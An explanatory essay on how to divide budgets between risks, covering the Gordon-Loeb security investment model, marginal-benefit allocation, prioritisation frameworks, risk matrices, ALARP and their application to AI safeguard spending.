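The best-known model of how much to spend on protection comes from information security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) model a company deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of data. The data's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more. L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z more dollars lowers an attack's probability of success from v to S(z, v).

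Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S(z, v), the probability that an attack succeeds after a company spends z on protecting data with initial vulnerability v. First, data that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the company spends, so S(z, 0) = 0. Second, if the company spends nothing, the vulnerability stays at v. Third, each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before, and enough money can bring it as close to zero as the company likes, but never to zero. This last assumption rules out S-shaped returns.

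The company wants the largest net benefit:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If S_z is the rate at which S changes as spending rises, the best amount z* satisfies

−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

If even the first dollar spent on protection would save less than a dollar, the best amount to spend is zero. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of companies that deploy AI, has a similar cut-off, below which a company should spend nothing on dedicated defence. Unlike with the threshold on an S-shaped curve, a larger programme would do no better here, because the first dollar is the most productive one.

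To get specific answers, Gordon and Loeb use two classes of function for S:

Class I: S = v / (αz + 1)^β

Class II: S = v^(αz + 1)

The constants α and β describe how effective spending is, with α above 0 and β at least 1. When it is worth spending anything, the best amounts are

Class I: z* = [(vβαL)^(1/(β + 1)) − 1] / α

Class II: z* = ln(−αvL × ln v) / (−α × ln v)

The table uses L = $1 million, α = 0.00001 per dollar and, for class I, β = 1.

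| Vulnerability | Expected loss | Share of risk removed by the first $10,000, class II | Loss prevented by the first $10,000, class II | Best spending, class II | Best spending, class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20,000 | 32% | $6,500 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 21% | $20,600 | $36,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | 7% | $33,500 | $179,000 | $124,000 |
| 80% | $800,000 | 2% | $17,700 | $260,000 | $183,000 |
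| 95% | $950,000 | 0.5% | $4,900 | $0 | $208,000 |

### Why the middle gets the money

In class II, risk falls exponentially with spending at any given vulnerability, but each dollar removes a smaller share of the risk when the vulnerability is higher. At a vulnerability of 2%, the first $10,000 removes almost a third of the risk, but the risk is too small for that to be worth the money. At 95%, the risk is large, but the money hardly reduces it. Spending is worthwhile only between about 3% and about 89%, and the best amount to spend peaks at around 76%. The first $10,000 prevents less loss at 80% than at 50%, but the best amount is still higher at 80% because the benefit of each further dollar falls more slowly.

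In Class I, the best spending never falls as vulnerability rises. The first $10,000 removes 9% of the risk whatever the vulnerability, so the same money always prevents more loss where the vulnerability is higher. Lelarge shows that the best spending also never falls in other models if an extra dollar always lowers the probability of a breach by at least as much when the vulnerability is higher.

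Gordon and Loeb illustrate class II with a company that plans to sell one of its divisions. So many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much, and the plan is almost certain to leak. Filters on an AI model with downloadable weights may be a similar case, because users can remove them.

Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that under class II no amount of spending reduces a vulnerability of exactly 100%. He thinks no real threat behaves this way. A study of Japanese companies by Tanaka and Matsuura offers some evidence for class II, but Willemson considers it remote because the study compared class II only with class I, and another curve might have fitted better. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, cites a different study, by Tanaka and colleagues, as confirmation that the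 best amount to spend doesn't always rise with vulnerability. That finding would count against class I, but curves other than class II could also produce it, so the idea that mid-level vulnerabilities should come first is best treated as a possibility to check.

An invented example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* shows how much the best level of spending depends on the assumed curve. It assumes that spending is more productive where vulnerability is high, the reverse of class II. For data worth $100 million, the best spending is then $4 million at 20% vulnerability, $3 million at 40%, $4 million at 60% and $3 million at 80%. The data at 80% gets less than the data at 60% because it is so cheap to fix.

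The model also covers risks that already have safeguards if v stands for the vulnerability that remains under them, but α then has to be estimated again. In the table, the optimal spending on data with a vulnerability of 50% is $179,000, which lowers the vulnerability to about 14%. If the company then enters 14% as a new starting point and keeps the old α, the class II formula gives an optimum of another $53,000, although nothing about the data or the attackers has changed. This happens because the formula assumes that the cheapest improvements are still available.

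### The 37% bound and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb proved that for both classes the best spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, where e is roughly 2.72. The exponential curve shows why. If q is the loss prevented by the first dollar, then

best spending ÷ expected loss = ln(q) / q

If the first dollar spent on protection prevents only $1.20 of loss, further spending soon stops paying for itself, and the best amount to spend is 15% of the expected loss. If the first dollar prevents $100, protection is so effective that 5% is enough. The best share peaks at 37%, when the first dollar prevents $2.72. The 37% bound is therefore a maximum rather than a target, and for class I with β = 1 the maximum is only 25%.

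Lelarge later proved that the bound holds for every log-convex curve. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether it held for all curves that meet their assumptions, and Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, a 2006 workshop paper, showed that it does not. His counterexamples use the curve

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and S = 0 from there on

where b is the sum that removes the risk completely. The best spending can reach a share of ((k − 1)/k)^(k − 1) of the expected loss. This approaches 50% as k falls towards 2, the lowest value consistent with the smoothness that Gordon and Loeb require. Their assumptions also forbid a risk of exactly zero, but Willemson gets round this by changing the far end of the curve without affecting the best amount. If he drops one technical requirement about smoothness, k can fall towards 1 and the share approaches 100%.

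The bound fails on these curves because each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before. With k close to 1, the risk falls almost in a straight line, as with the heap of rubbish. Suppose the expected loss is $500,000, complete protection costs $450,000, and every dollar removes the same amount of risk. Each dollar then prevents $1.11 of loss, so the company should spend all $450,000, or 90% of the expected loss.

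Fixed costs can also push spending above the bound. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has some security in place and can add to it gradually. If the company must first pay $50,000 to set up a new system against an expected loss of $500,000, total spending can rise by 10 percentage points, to as much as 47% of that loss.

These conditions are easy to overlook when applying the rule to a new field. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents, such as human review and automatic cut-offs, and concludes that an organisation spending more than about a third of the expected harm is over-insuring. This is right for controls with log-convex returns and no large set-up cost. But an organisation whose controls work only once they are complete could follow this advice and stop spending too early.

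The losses that most concern AI safety funders are also outside the model's scope. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume the company cares only about the average outcome. A breach can also harm people outside the company, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* notes that the best level of spending is then higher for society than for the company. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much the world should spend on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

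### Which shape fits AI safeguards?

Models of AI safety spending have to assume a curve for how quickly further protection loses value. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's, though for different reasons. Different kinds of safety work probably follow different curves, so no single formula is likely to fit a whole budget.

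Filters and account bans are the best candidates for log-convex returns, at least after the initial set-up, because developers can add them one at a time and tend to start with the easiest gains. Research on detecting hidden aims fits the logarithmic rule better, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. Returns to securing a model's weights look S-shaped if a thief needs only one unprotected copy. Reviewing suspicious conversations by hand may have nearly constant returns until reviewers run out of equally suspicious ones.

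A developer can test some of these guesses by building the same safeguard with different amounts of effort and having new attackers try each version. If each added unit of effort cuts the attack success rate by the same proportion, that suggests exponential decline, while a cut of the same number of percentage points for each doubling of effort suggests logarithmic returns. The UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold increase in jailbreak time between two models, but that figure isn't enough to identify the pattern. A developer would also need to know how much effort went into each model's safeguards and how jailbreak time translates into a chance of harm.

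Small tests may not show whether further protection loses value. Suppose that attacks succeed 40% of the time at first, and that each unit of work removes a fifth of the remaining successes. After one, two and three units, the success rate is 32%, 26% and 20%. If each unit instead removed seven percentage points, the rates would be 33%, 26% and 19%. With 300 attempts at each level, chance alone could move any of these figures by about five points, so the results wouldn't distinguish the two patterns. After six units, however, the success rate would be about 10% in the first case and zero in the second. A developer would therefore learn more by testing widely spaced levels of effort, such as one unit and six, than neighbouring ones.

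No such experiment is possible for a research problem that only has to be solved once, so a funder has to rely on how long comparable problems took and on what researchers consider the easiest and hardest plausible cases. The estimate for the hardest case needs particular care while the problem is unsolved. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, raising that estimate from 10,000 researcher-years to 100,000 halves the estimated chance of solving the problem in the next researcher-year.

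## How should a fixed budget be divided between several risks?

A funder has divided a budget as well as possible when the last dollar spent on each funded risk reduces expected loss by the same amount, and the first dollar spent on any unfunded risk would reduce it by no more than that.

Suppose the last researcher-year a funder spent on securing a model's files removed 0.2 percentage points of risk, while one more researcher-year on filters would remove 0.3. If the two harms are equally large, moving one researcher-year from security to filters lowers the total risk by 0.1 percentage points within the same budget. Each further move gains less, because the security work being cut is more productive than what was cut before, and the filter work being added is less productive than what was added before. Once a researcher-year removes the same amount of risk in both areas, moving anyone in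 either direction would raise the total risk.

The rule depends only on how much the last unit of effort spent on each risk achieves. Under the best division, one risk may therefore receive several times as much effort as another and still be the larger of the two.

### The rule as an equation

Let x_i be the effort spent on risk i, R_i(x_i) the expected loss that remains after it, and X the whole budget. The funder wants the smallest possible sum of the R_i, with the x_i adding up to X and none of them negative. The standard technique, Lagrange's method, puts a price λ on each unit of effort:

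L = Σ R_i(x_i) + λ × (Σ x_i − X)

If R_i′ is the rate at which the remaining loss changes with effort, then −R_i′ is the marginal benefit. The best division satisfies

−R_i′(x_i) = λ for every funded risk

−R_i′(0) ≤ λ for every unfunded risk

Economists call λ the shadow price. It is roughly what one more unit of budget would achieve.

Špačková and Straub (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis for optimization of risk protection under budget constraints*, derive the same condition for regions that share a flood protection budget. They minimise the sum of risk and cost, so if the budget covers every worthwhile measure, the last euro spent in each region prevents exactly one euro of expected damage. Gordon and Loeb's company stops spending at the same point. On a tighter budget, the last euro must prevent more than one euro of expected damage, and this amount must still be the same in every region.

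### Solving the three-risk example

The example of A, B and C left ten units of effort to divide among remaining risks of 2%, 5% and 1%, with equal harms. Suppose now that effort x lowers each remaining risk r to

r × e^(−kx)

where k is 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. Each risk then falls by a fixed share per unit: 26% for A, 10% for B and 18% for C. The marginal benefit at the start is r × k, or 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points per unit. A whole first unit removes slightly less than that, because the benefit is already falling while the unit is being used.

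The table gives the percentage points that each successive unit would remove.

| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2nd | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 3rd | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 4th | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 5th | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 6th | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 8th | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

A funder can find the best division by allocating one unit at a time, each to the risk where it would bring the largest reduction. The first unit goes to A, the next three to B, the fifth to A, and so on, until A has three units and B has seven.

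*AoI-Aware Multi-Robot Sensing and Transport on Connected Graphs* (2026), a paper on assigning robots to tasks, compares lists of benefits to prove that this kind of procedure works. Any division of ten units takes ten numbers from the table, and the procedure takes the ten largest, so no other division has a larger total benefit. The proof requires diminishing returns, because if a large number sat below a small one in the same column, a funder could reach it only by taking the small one first. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) credits the result to work by Fox in 1966.

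If the funder can split units, the equation gives the exact answer. Setting r × k × e^(−kx) equal to λ gives

x = ln(rk / λ) / k

for any risk where rk is above λ, and zero for the others. The amounts add up to ten when λ is about 0.247, which gives 2.96 units to A, 7.04 to B and none to C. The remaining risks are then 0.82%, 2.47% and 1%, and the total falls from 8% to 4.30%.

If the 2% estimate of A's remaining risk is right, the first 0.6 of a unit goes to A, even though safeguards have already removed 90% of its inherent risk. At that point A's marginal benefit has fallen to 0.5 points, the same as B's, and a quarter of each further unit goes to A and three-quarters to B. C receives effort only if the budget exceeds 12.8 units.

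### Dividing a budget without seeing every option

Nobody at a large funder or company has a table like this for every project. Špačková and Straub propose that the central office announce λ, the minimum that a unit of spending must achieve. Each region then funds whatever meets the minimum, without knowing what the others are doing. The minimum was too low if the money runs out early and too high if some is left over. They admit that planners can rarely repeat the process until spending matches the budget, and suggest starting with rough data from a few typical regions.

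*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tries to equalise marginal returns across its work on global health and poverty. In Oehlsen's example, a grantmaker chooses between malaria treatment in Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States. The grantmaker would fund malaria treatment until another dollar there saved no more children than a dollar spent on cancer, and might end up funding both, with a much larger malaria programme. Open Philanthropy at first used a simpler minimum standard, which was that a grant had to compare well with giving cash to people in extreme poverty, according to Coefficient Giving's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*.

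The method Oehlsen describes requires a common unit for benefits. She limits it to the funder's global health portfolio and excludes the funder's work on global catastrophic risks.

Returns on spending can become very different across fields when nobody compares them. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. These are average costs rather than marginal ones, and controlling toxins may have benefits besides saving lives. Even so, a sensible division of money would be unlikely to leave a gap of almost 150-fold between medical measures and toxin control.

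The comparison in the table can also settle where extra safety effort should come from. In Gan's model, an AI lab can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research, and a regulator asks which source reduces the risk of catastrophe more for each unit of service that customers lose. Slowing capability research also reduces service to customers, because better models arrive later, and so do the chips that the research would have freed. In the baseline, taking compute from capability research reduces risk more per unit of lost service if customers would get less than 63.5% of the compute once that research was finished. This threshold rises as safety work takes more compute from customers, because each further unit taken reduces their service by more. These results depend on an assumed scenario.

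### How much do simpler rules lose?

Funders often divide money by rules of thumb that need less information. The table applies several to the ten units.

| Rule | Units to A, B, C | Total risk left | Reduction, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal benefit | 2.96, 7.04, 0 | 4.30% | 100% |
| In proportion to residual risk | 2.5, 6.25, 1.25 | 4.40% | 97% |
| Equal shares | 3.33 each | 4.83% | 86% |
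| Everything on B | 0, 10, 0 | 4.84% | 85% |
| In proportion to inherent risk | 7.14, 1.79, 1.07 | 5.22% | 75% |
| Everything on A | 10, 0, 0 | 6.10% | 51% |

Small departures from the best division raise the total risk only slightly. Moving one unit from B to A raises it by only 0.05 points, because near the best division a unit reduces either risk by almost the same amount. Moving two units raises it by 0.18 points, almost four times as much. A funder therefore doesn't need precise estimates of k, but does need to avoid a division that is off by several units.

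Dividing the budget in proportion to inherent risk gives A 7.14 units, which is more than four too many. At that point, spending on A removes only 0.07 points of risk per unit, while spending on B still removes 0.42. A funder who ranked the risks by inherent size and funded only the largest would do even worse, because the whole budget would go to A. The same would happen if a funder correctly saw that A offers the best first unit but never compared the risks again.

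Dividing the budget by residual risk works well in this example partly by luck. The rule ignores how easily each risk can be reduced, but the largest remaining risk here is also the one that needs the most effort. If B were much harder to reduce, with a k of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the rule would leave a total risk of 6.14%, compared with 5.93% for equal shares and 5.78% for the best division.

Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, found a similar pattern in simulations. Many commercial risk-management products score risks with formulas such as probability times impact, but budgets that followed such scores sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction. Ranking options by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except on the smallest budgets. Cox assumed that the options did not affect one another and chose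 conditions that favoured the simple formulas, so these formulas may do worse in practice.

Equal shares appeal to funders because they look fair and require no estimates. The US Department of Homeland Security has used a partial version for its grants, giving every state a minimum amount before distributing the rest. Quadrifoglio (2021) quotes a critic, De Rugy, who objected that no reasoned analysis supported spreading the money this way. Equal shares are a reasonable start if a funder knows nothing about how the risks differ, but even rough knowledge that one risk is five times as large as another is worth using.

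### Projects that cannot be split

The rule assumes that the funder can add effort in small amounts, but many safeguards work only once they are complete. A half-built secure data centre, for example, protects nothing. Choosing among projects that must be funded in full or not at all, under a fixed budget, is known as the knapsack problem.

Todinov (2014), in *Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options*, gives an example with four projects and a budget of $30 million.

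| Project | Cost | Expected loss removed | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $33 million | $3.30 |
| 2 | $7 million | $20.9 million | $2.99 |
| 3 | $14 million | $26 million | $1.86 |
| 4 | $16 million | $28 million | $1.75 |

Choosing projects in order of benefit per dollar selects 1 and 2. They remove $53.9 million of expected loss for $17 million, and the remaining $13 million isn't enough to fund either of the others. Projects 1 and 4 together cost $26 million and remove $61 million, so Todinov is mistaken in writing that 3 and 4 remove the most risk, at $54 million.

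His broader argument still holds after the correction, but less strongly. Choosing projects 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 2 costs $9 million more and removes $7.1 million more, or only 79 cents per extra dollar. The company should choose 1 and 2 if it can use the extra money elsewhere, but 1 and 4 if the budget lapses at the end of the year.

Ranking projects by benefit per dollar is still the right habit. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013) criticises funders who subtract costs from benefits instead of dividing, or who ignore costs altogether. But the ratio can mislead when a funder has to pick one of several versions of the same project. Špačková and Straub give an example with six regions, using invented figures based on real cases. One region can choose between two flood schemes. The cheaper one costs €8 million and lowers expected damage from €92.4 million to €50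 million, preventing an average of €5.30 of damage per euro. The more expensive one costs €19 million and lowers the damage to €0.7 million, an average of €4.80 per euro. Yet the extra €11 million would prevent another €49 million of damage, or about €4.50 per euro, far more than it could achieve in most of the other regions. With €35 million to spend across all six regions, three common rules based on average ratios each left about €68 million of expected damage, while comparing the extra benefit with the extra cost left €32 million.

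When projects must be funded whole or not at all, a small increase in the budget can also change the best division abruptly. With €18 million, the best combination leaves €92 million of damage. With €19 million, it leaves €66 million, because the agency can just afford the more expensive scheme if it gives up the existing protection in another region. An organisation may therefore do better to save leftover money than to spend it on whatever small project fits.

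### When effort should be concentrated

With increasing returns, the division that equalizes marginal benefits can be the worst one instead of the best. Suppose two risks are 10% each and both follow the S-shaped curve described earlier, on which four units of effort lower a risk to 6.5% and eight units lower it to 0.3%. Splitting eight units evenly leaves a total risk of 13.0%, while putting all eight on one risk leaves 10.3%. The even split satisfies the equation because the marginal benefits are equal, but moving effort from either risk to the other would lower the total.

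Giving each unit to the risk it reduces most also fails here, because the first units achieve so little that the procedure may never begin. A funder should usually finish one programme before starting the next. With sixteen units, each risk can receive the eight it needs, and the total risk falls to about 0.6%.

Todinov describes a physical version of this problem. Several parallel pipelines supply a plant, which keeps running if any one of them works, and each pipeline works only if all its sections do. Suppose there are two pipelines, each with two old sections, and that old sections fail 40% of the time and new ones 10%. Replacing both sections of one pipeline lowers the chance of losing supply from 41% to 12%, while replacing one section in each lowers it only to 21%. Similarly, if a defence works only when all its parts do, it may be better to finish improving it before starting on another.

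*Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, treats the equal-marginal rule as a textbook benchmark but recommends a different approach, because the costs in its problem do not have the shape the rule requires. AI safety funders should also check whether the rule fits their problem, since it could spread money too thinly over work with S-shaped returns, such as securing every copy of a model.

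### People and money that cannot move

The rule also assumes that effort can be moved from one risk to another. A specialist in biological weapons can't switch to analysing the internal computations of a language model next month, and donors often restrict what their money may fund. Each restricted pool of people or money then has its own λ, and the funder can equalise benefits only within that pool.

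Suppose that six of the ten units in the example are people who can work only on A, and the other four can work only on B. The total risk left is then 4.68% instead of 4.30%. The last effort on A removes 0.10 percentage points of risk per unit, compared with 0.34 on B. Retraining people from A to work on B would reduce the total risk even if they were only half as productive after switching, because moving one unit would add 0.12 points at A and remove 0.16 at B. It would usually be easier to direct new hiring to B and leave the specialists where they are.

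Computing power is easier to reassign than people, though not perfectly so. According to Gan, Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated equipment poorly suited to the new ones.

### Work that reduces several risks at once

Some projects lower more than one risk. Better monitoring of a model's use, for instance, might catch both criminals and a model that acts against its instructions. The benefit of such a project is the sum of its effects on all the risks.

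Suppose that each unit of monitoring lowers all three risks at once, A at a rate of 0.1, B at 0.08 and C at 0.1. Specialised work lowers only one risk per unit, but at higher rates of 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. The first unit of monitoring removes 0.2 percentage points from A, 0.4 from B and 0.1 from C. That total of 0.7 is more than the 0.6 removed by a unit of specialised work on A. In this example all ten units should go to monitoring, which reduces the total risk to 3.35%, compared with the 4.30% that specialised work can reach.

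An organisation with a separate programme for each risk could easily overlook the value of a project that helps with risks A, B and C. The manager for A would prefer the work already under way because the project does only a third as much for A, and the managers for B and C would also prefer their own projects. Someone has to add up the benefits across programmes before the managers turn the project down.

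The opposite error, overfunding research that is said to help with many risks, is just as possible, because such a benefit is easy to claim and hard to check. If monitoring worked at half the assumed rates, its first unit would remove 0.35 points, less than a first unit spent on A or B, so it should get none of the ten units.

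## How well do the prioritisation frameworks in use handle reduced risks?

Few organisations estimate a return curve for every risk. Most set priorities more simply, by scoring problems on a few factors, placing risks on a coloured chart, setting a limit on how much risk they will accept, or ranking projects by value for money. These methods lead to very different conclusions about a risk such as A in the three-risk example, which safeguards have already cut from 20% to 2%.

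### Importance, solvability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy used these criteria to choose the fields it funds. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls them scale, solvability and neglectedness. It warns that people who judge the factors informally may count the same thing twice.

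The factors can avoid this if their units cancel when multiplied:

marginal benefit = importance × solvability × neglectedness

importance = the benefit of solving the whole remaining problem

solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort

neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ units of effort added

Solvability was originally a qualitative score. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes how the organisation redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That might be 10% to 100% for an easy problem and only 1% for a slow one. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* explains that, in practice, users score each factor on a logarithmic scale and add the scores, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

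To apply this to A, B and C, suppose that earlier teams spent nine units of effort on A, two on B without success, and four on C. Further work reduces each risk at the same rate as before.

| Risk | Remaining risk, in percentage points | Share removed by 1% more effort | Increase in effort from one unit | Product, in points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.7% | 11% | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.5 |
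| C | 1 | 0.8% | 25% | 0.2 |

The products equal the marginal benefits calculated earlier, so the framework correctly assigns the first effort to A. Past effort doesn't affect the result, because it raises solvability and lowers neglectedness by the same factor.

Importance has to measure the remaining risk. If a funder enters A's inherent risk of 20% and leaves the other columns unchanged, the product is 6 points per unit, which is impossible for a risk with only 2 points left. The funder also has to recalculate as work proceeds, because A soon stops being the best choice.

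### How loose scoring penalises a reduced risk

Earlier sections used "tractability" to mean the share of the remaining risk that one unit of effort removes. In that sense, it equals solvability multiplied by neglectedness, so importance times tractability is already the marginal benefit. But effective altruists often use "tractability" to mean solvability alone. If a scorer bases the tractability score on what one more researcher could achieve and then adds a score for neglectedness, they count neglectedness twice.

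In the example, this mistake divides each marginal benefit by past effort a second time. A's 0.6 becomes 0.07, B's 0.5 becomes 0.25 and C's 0.2 becomes 0.05. B now looks almost four times as good as A, although a little more effort would do slightly more good if spent on A. The error is worst for risks that have already received a lot of work, which is usually why they are partly mitigated.

Another mistake is to define the problem differently for different factors. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a forum post on back-of-the-envelope calculations with this framework, warns against using a broad problem to estimate importance and a narrow one to estimate neglectedness. Suppose 500 people work on a 10% risk, and five of them work on a part that accounts for 1 percentage point. The whole risk has 0.02 percentage points per worker, and the narrow part has 0.2. Dividing the whole 10% by the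 five specialists gives 2, which makes the narrow problem look ten times as promising as it is. The post also warns against being too optimistic about how much of a problem anyone can solve. Some of A's remaining 2% may come from causes that no current method can affect.

### Neglectedness as a guess about the return curve

Past effort is worth measuring even if it cancels out, because solvability is hard to estimate and past effort gives a rough idea of how far along its return curve a problem is. Under the logarithmic rule, one more unit of effort achieves ten times as much on a problem that has received a tenth as much effort. A funder who believes that returns are logarithmic, and knows of no other difference between two equally important problems, should choose the more neglected one.

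With other curves, neglectedness can be a poor guide. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, the first unit removed 0.2 percentage points and the fifth removed 2.5, so a funder with one unit to spend would have done better to choose the less neglected programme. If every unit removes the same amount until the problem is gone, past effort doesn't affect how much the next unit removes. A problem may also be neglected because others looked into it and found nothing useful to do.

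For a partly mitigated risk, the type of past work matters as well as the amount. Suppose all nine units of work on A went into filters against known jailbreaks, and most of the remaining risk comes from theft of the model's weights. Work on theft would then still be at the start of its own return curve. Past effort lowers the value of new effort only if it used up opportunities that the new effort would otherwise have taken.

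Critics reasonably ask why anyone should estimate three factors separately if their product is just the marginal benefit. One reply is that people can often estimate and check the parts more easily than the whole. In a passage quoted in *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, supporters also call the method "simply a heuristic" and accept that problems that score badly may contain outstanding opportunities. A reduced risk could easily contain one, such as completing an unfinished monitor, that an average score for the whole problem would hide.

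### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Assessors put each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour gives its priority. In the oil industry, green usually means that the risk is acceptable, yellow means that the company should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means that the company must act, according to an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. Military and national standards helped spread the method, and the World Health Organization uses it for public health emergencies.

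Risk matrices are quick to use and need little data. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents them as a screening tool to decide which issues to treat first and which to set aside for now. But organisations often also use them to rank risks and allocate money. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. One reason is that very different risks can fall into the same cell.

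A, B and C show how this happens. Their harms are equal, so they differ only in likelihood. Suppose the matrix has one band for probabilities from 1% to 10%, and others above and below it. Without safeguards, A was in the top band. Now all three risks are in the middle band, so they have the same colour. The best division of ten units would cut B's probability from 5% to about 2.5% without changing its colour. A manager who wanted to show progress on the chart would instead push A and C just below 1%, which takes less than three units, and give up on B, which would need sixteen.

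Risks can also end up in the wrong order. Cox's demonstration uses scales that run from 0 to 1 and a matrix with only four cells, divided at 0.5 on each axis. A risk that is high on both scales gets a high rating, one that is low on both gets a low rating, and the other two combinations get a medium rating. The true size of a risk is its frequency times its severity. Cox then assumes that more severe harms are less frequent, so that

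frequency = z − severity

When the frequency and severity of each harm add up to 0.75, a harm with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. Its risk, the product of the two, is 0.035, and the matrix rates it medium. A harm with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, four times as large, but the matrix rates it low because both scores are below 0.5. Because the product is largest when frequency and severity are both moderate, the matrix ranks every such pair of medium and low risks in the wrong order, which is worse than choosing between them at random.

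The result depends on this negative correlation between likelihood and severity. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the proof, notes that a matrix can also misrank risks when the two are independent, but a negative correlation can make its ranking worse than a random one.

Successful risk management can create the negative correlation. People usually work hardest to prevent the worst harms, which makes those harms rarer, while milder harms stay common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, therefore expect the problem in many, if not most, situations where organisations use matrices. AI risks would probably follow the same pattern if developers had concentrated their safeguards on the most severe ones.

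Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The low-risk category covered a thousandfold range, but Cox's ranking error appeared only after they added four hypothetical cases based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

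So the flaw is real, but this test gives little reason to expect it in every matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend using matrices to start a discussion about priorities, not to make the decision. They also describe a partial remedy from Alberta's drinking water guidance, in which assessors assign numbers to likelihood and severity and multiply them before placing a risk on the grid. That should keep the ranking in line with the estimates, but the product doesn't measure how much the next unit of effort would achieve.

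### Limits on tolerable risk

Some regulators and companies start by deciding how much risk is too much. In Britain, the main rule is that an organisation must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal gave the phrase its accepted meaning in 1949, in a case about a coal miner's death. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

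The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets upper and lower limits on the risks to which this rule applies. As a guide, it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to somebody else's activity. Below about 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually demand further action. If a risk falls between these limits, the organisation has to keep reducing it until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

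ALARP can come close to the equal-marginal-benefit rule, with the regulator's cut-off acting as the shadow price. If a regulator considers a unit of effort grossly disproportionate once it removes less than 0.25 percentage points of risk, the organisation would put 2.9 units into A, 6.9 into B and none into C. This is almost the same as the best division of ten units.

The match depends on using the same cut-off everywhere, but British regulators expect organisations to accept a greater disproportion between cost and benefit when the risk is higher. An organisation may therefore spend more to remove a given amount of risk at a dangerous site than at a safer one. ALARP also applies to each organisation separately, so it does not move money to companies that could use it better.

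A simple limit gives less guidance. Under the 3% limit considered earlier, only B needs more work. B's risk reaches 3% after 5.1 units, and the limit gives no reason to spend the other 4.9. If those units go unspent, the total risk is 6%, compared with 4.3% under the best division.

If the limit is 0.5%, all three risks exceed it, and the limit does not rank them. A manager might try to bring as many as possible within the limit. That would take 4.6 units of effort for A and 3.5 for C, leaving 1.9 for B. Two of the three risks would pass, but the total risk would still be 5.1%, because most of the effort would go to risks that were already small.

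### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers mostly set their thresholds by capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each main category of severe danger. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way.

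Capability thresholds are closer to limits on inherent risk, since they concern what a model could do without safeguards. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability or size of the harm that remains after safeguards are applied, for example by allowing no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. Capability thresholds are easier to test but do not measure that harm.

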